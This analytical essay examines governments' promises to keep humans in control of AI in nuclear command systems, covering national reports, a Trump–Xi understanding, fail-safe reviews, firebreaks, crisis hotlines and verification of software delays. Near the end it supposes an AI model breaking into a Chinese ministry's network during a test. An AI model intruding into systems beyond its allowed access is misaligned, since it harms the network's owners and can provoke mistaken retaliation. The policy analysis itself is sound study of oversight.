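Congress then made it US policy, in Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, that the use of AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The policy covers the steps after the president decides, such as sending the order and turning the launch keys, but not how the president reaches the decision.

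In its national report for the 2026 meeting of NPT members, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration dropped the 2022 phrase "all actions critical to", under which people had to take part in every critical step. Officials could now argue that an officer who read out an AI summary was the human who informed the president, even though the new wording sounds stricter.

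France referred back to the 2022 paper. Russia reported that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs, with strict oversight by its top leaders. China had written in a November 2025 white paper that people must take "ultimate responsibility" and keep weapons systems under human control. The conference ended without an agreed outcome document, according to Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

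### The Shenzhen understanding

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI. Bessent added that both sides accepted that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

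As Bessent described it, this is the broadest and loosest of the commitments. It covers conventional war as well as nuclear weapons, and perhaps cyber operations. But a person can be involved in an operation without controlling it, and nobody has defined "major".

China's official account of the meeting contains no matching language. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". His appeal is not a joint commitment and does not mention military decisions.

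The two leaders may still have agreed privately on what Bessent described. But after the Beijing summit in May, the White House also listed agreements on Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements did not affirm, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. Nine days after the Shenzhen meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

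### Time, information or a signature

| Commitment | What people must do | Secures time? | Secures information? | Secures human authorisation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Control and take part in all critical steps of informing and executing | No | Partly | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No | No | Yes |
| Section 1638, defence act for 2025 | Act to carry out the president's decision | No | No | Yes, for execution |
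| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Be in the loop for informing and executing | No | Partly | Yes |
| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Play a decisive role | No | No | Probably |
| Shenzhen, in Bessent's account | Be involved in major military operations | No | No | Not clearly |

The two entries marked "partly" require a person to help prepare the information, but they allow all of it to come from sources the software has already processed.

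The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" has the same gap. A weapon meets it if an operator must select and authorise the target, so an officer with five seconds, one screen and nothing to compare it with counts as a human in the loop. The evidence on hurried approval suggests that such an officer would catch few errors.

Perimeter's duty officers would satisfy most of these texts, even though they would have little more to go on than sensor readings and a dead communication line. The American "dead hand" that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, in which AI would carry out responses the president had chosen in advance, is a harder case. A lawyer could argue that it respects the Biden–Xi wording because a human made the decision, even if months earlier. Section 1638, the narrower American text, is stronger here, because the system would break its principle by carrying out the response without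 any person acting at the time.

Most of the promises also leave out actions short of a nuclear launch that could lead to nuclear war. An autonomous drone might strike a command post, or a cyber agent might disable a satellite that relays nuclear warnings. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that AI-planned attacks on nuclear infrastructure could provoke nuclear retaliation. Of the six promises, only the Shenzhen understanding might cover such attacks, if both governments regard them as major.

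Isabelle Williams argues more broadly in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that it is unclear what human control means if leaders rely on AI assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that they cannot keep up without it. A government could answer her first concern by promising that the president will hear from someone who has read the raw sensor data. It would find it harder to promise the president enough time to decide, because that depends on whether its forces and command links would survive an attack.

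### Russia's objection and the votes in New York

In December 2024 comments on a United Nations resolution about military AI, Russia called human control an important limit. But it opposed using "meaningful human control", "explainability" and several similar terms in international agreements because international law does not define them.

The objection has some force. If Washington thinks meaningful control requires two independent sensors and Moscow thinks it requires one signature, both can sign the same text without changing anything. But Russia rejected the terms that describe the quality of control, and its own phrase, "decisive role", is no clearer. A government troubled by vagueness could propose definitions that specify, for example, how many independent sources an officer must see before endorsing an alert.

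The UN General Assembly adopted a broad resolution on military AI in late 2024, with Russia and North Korea voting against. A year later it adopted another, specifically on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. More than 100 countries voted for it, and the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against. Both had already promised human control in their own words, so their votes don't show that they want machines to launch missiles. They seem to prefer promises they can word and interpret themselves.

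### Reviews and firebreaks

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews, in which independent experts periodically examine nuclear and related systems for ways an accident, a mistake or an unauthorised person could cause a launch. Williams thinks AI undermines the assumptions behind earlier reviews, for instance that systems behave as their designers intended and that engineers can test them adequately.

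A review can add usable time if its members follow a simulated warning from sensor to president and record how long each step takes. They might find that two alerts come from the same data source, or that the president gets none of the minutes saved by faster software. The government could fix both problems without consulting anyone.

Software changes faster than reviewers work. If engineers update a warning program every month, a review every five years covers only one version in 60. The government would need to require a new review after each major update. Secrecy is another limit, because a classified review may make a country safer but does not reassure its rivals.

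The European Leadership Network, the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab call the principle in Section 1638 necessary but insufficient. Their joint project, described in the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, aims to produce more specific measures. Specialists will draw up policy options for limiting the risks of AI in nuclear operations and test them in tabletop exercises based on American procedures. They will then ask experts on other nuclear states whether the measures would work there.

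Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, describes barriers built into command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation. One could stop a warning program from changing the alert level of bombers until an officer had approved the change. Another could keep cyber agents out of networks that carry nuclear orders. The approval requirement would give the officer time only if the rules also allowed a pause. Keeping cyber agents out of the networks would prevent some crises from starting, which is more valuable than gaining a few minutes during a crisis.

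He also wants militaries to report regularly on their use of AI, accept independent audits and move away from plans for prompt retaliation. The last step would add the most time because it would remove the deadline. It is also the step nuclear planners have resisted longest.

The project's exercises could supply missing evidence. If teams faced the same warning with and without a firebreak, observers could record how long they took and how often they wrongly recommended a launch. A measure that works in an American exercise might still fail in Russia, where more of the force depends on launching early.

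### Calling the other side

Communication links add time by supplying information that a country's own sensors cannot. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has a project, CATALINK, to build a communication system resilient enough for a crisis. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) present their institute's case for practice before any emergency.

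A communication link between governments helps only if someone answers and the message reaches the people who need it. China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch reached Russia but not its radar crews.

The other government's answer must also be informative. Suppose American officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that China ordered a cyberattack, and that an innocent government would always deny it while a guilty one would deny it nine times in ten. A denial lowers the chance of guilt only to about 47 per cent. If China also provides computer logs that an innocent government could always produce and a guilty one could forge one time in 20, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. Governments therefore need to agree in advance on what evidence they will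 exchange, as well as which telephone number to call.

On 20 September 2026 Bessent said that the United States had suggested a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. The officials had discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warnings of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

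Within a week, the U.S. and Chinese governments both announced a "bilateral communication channel" for such incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical, but the White House wrote "SI" where Beijing wrote "AI". Neither passage defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

The channel would suit a case in which an American company's AI model broke into a Chinese ministry's network during a test, because a prompt notice could explain the intrusion before anyone planned a response. But the company would first have to notice the error and tell Washington, which would alert Beijing, which would tell the ministry. If each of these four steps took two hours, the explanation would arrive after eight hours, which is soon enough to prevent a mistaken retaliation but far too late in the case of a missile warning.

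### A wait that nobody can inspect

Inspectors can look under a missile's nose cone to confirm that the warhead is missing, but they have no similar way to verify a three-minute wait in a warning program. An engineer could delete the wait in seconds after they leave. The host could also show them one version of the program and run another.

Computer security offers a partial remedy. Engineers can calculate a program's digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters a single line. A sealed device could report the fingerprint of the program actually running. Inspectors would still have to trust that the device was attached to the right computer, and a government would be very unlikely to give a rival that much access to its nuclear command system. The device also would not detect an officer who telephoned the president before the delay ended.

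In the earlier game between two countries with vulnerable forces, mutual restraint could last only if each had more than a one-in-three chance of noticing the other's preparations in time. If a country broke its promise to keep humans in control by deleting a line of code, the other's chance of noticing in time would be close to zero.

A country would also gain much less by cheating, however. Secretly deleting a three-minute wait would only let it react three minutes sooner, with missiles that were on alert anyway, whereas a country that secretly re-alerts its missiles may be able to attack an opponent that cannot fire back. Verification matters far more if the software blocks the launch itself, for example by locking every missile for 72 hours, because secretly removing that lock would give a country the same advantage as secretly re-alerting its missiles.

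Supporters of unilateral delays reply that a government does not need to check its rival if its own delay protects it. A country that launched by mistake would face retaliation whatever software its rival uses. Britain lengthened its submarines' notice to fire without inspecting any other country's, and the United States took its bombers off alert in 1991 before it knew how Moscow would respond.

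The reply holds best for a country that would lose little by waiting three minutes, such as the United States when it has submarines at sea and working command links. Russian leaders who feared losing missiles on submarines in port could lose a good deal in that time, so they might reject the same delay even if Washington had already adopted it.

A unilateral delay also does nothing to reduce the rival's risk of launching by mistake. Suppose two countries each have a one-in-1,000 chance per year of a mistaken launch, and a delay halves that chance for the country that adopts it. If both adopt the delay, their combined risk falls from about two in 1,000 to about one in 1,000. If only one does, it falls to about 1.5 in 1,000. Acting alone therefore achieves half of the joint benefit, which is a good result for a measure that needs no negotiation.

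The benefit of a deliberate delay lasts only if leaders keep to it when they are frightened. They can cancel it secretly, so cancelling will not alarm the other side as loading bombers would, but outsiders will not know to object. A government could make secret cancellation harder by requiring two senior officials to approve it and keeping a permanent log for later review.

### Will they go further?

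Perry World House argues that AI in nuclear systems may be a more promising subject for agreement than either AI or nuclear weapons in general. Governments have found it fairly easy to reject the idea of letting an algorithm launch missiles. Rapid progress in AI would not necessarily make an agreement obsolete, because militaries are slow to adopt new technology. Much of that technology is commercial, so negotiators can refer to testing standards that are already partly public.

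The September announcements support this view because they show that Washington and Beijing can publish matching statements. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also jointly declared that nuclear war "must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

Sceptics can point out that the same declaration contained no timetable and no arms control commitments, and that Putin said nobody would have to comply with the summit's decisions (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day he met Xi (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). He also told NBC that the two had not discussed what their "minimum guardrails" for AI would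 be (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

The sceptics' best evidence is that no government has had to remove a program, slow a procedure or admit an inspector to keep its promise. Perry World House itself notes that states like to preserve their flexibility while a technology is new. Kimball writes that all three militaries are racing to add AI to command systems so they can process information faster and gain what the Pentagon calls "decision advantage". A required wait would reduce that advantage.

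Governments are therefore most likely to agree on measures that don't limit how fast each military can act, such as notices, telephone links and shared definitions. They are much less likely to agree on verified waits, and those that want them will probably have to adopt them alone. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They could start by publishing the Shenzhen understanding in both languages, with a definition of "major military operation".
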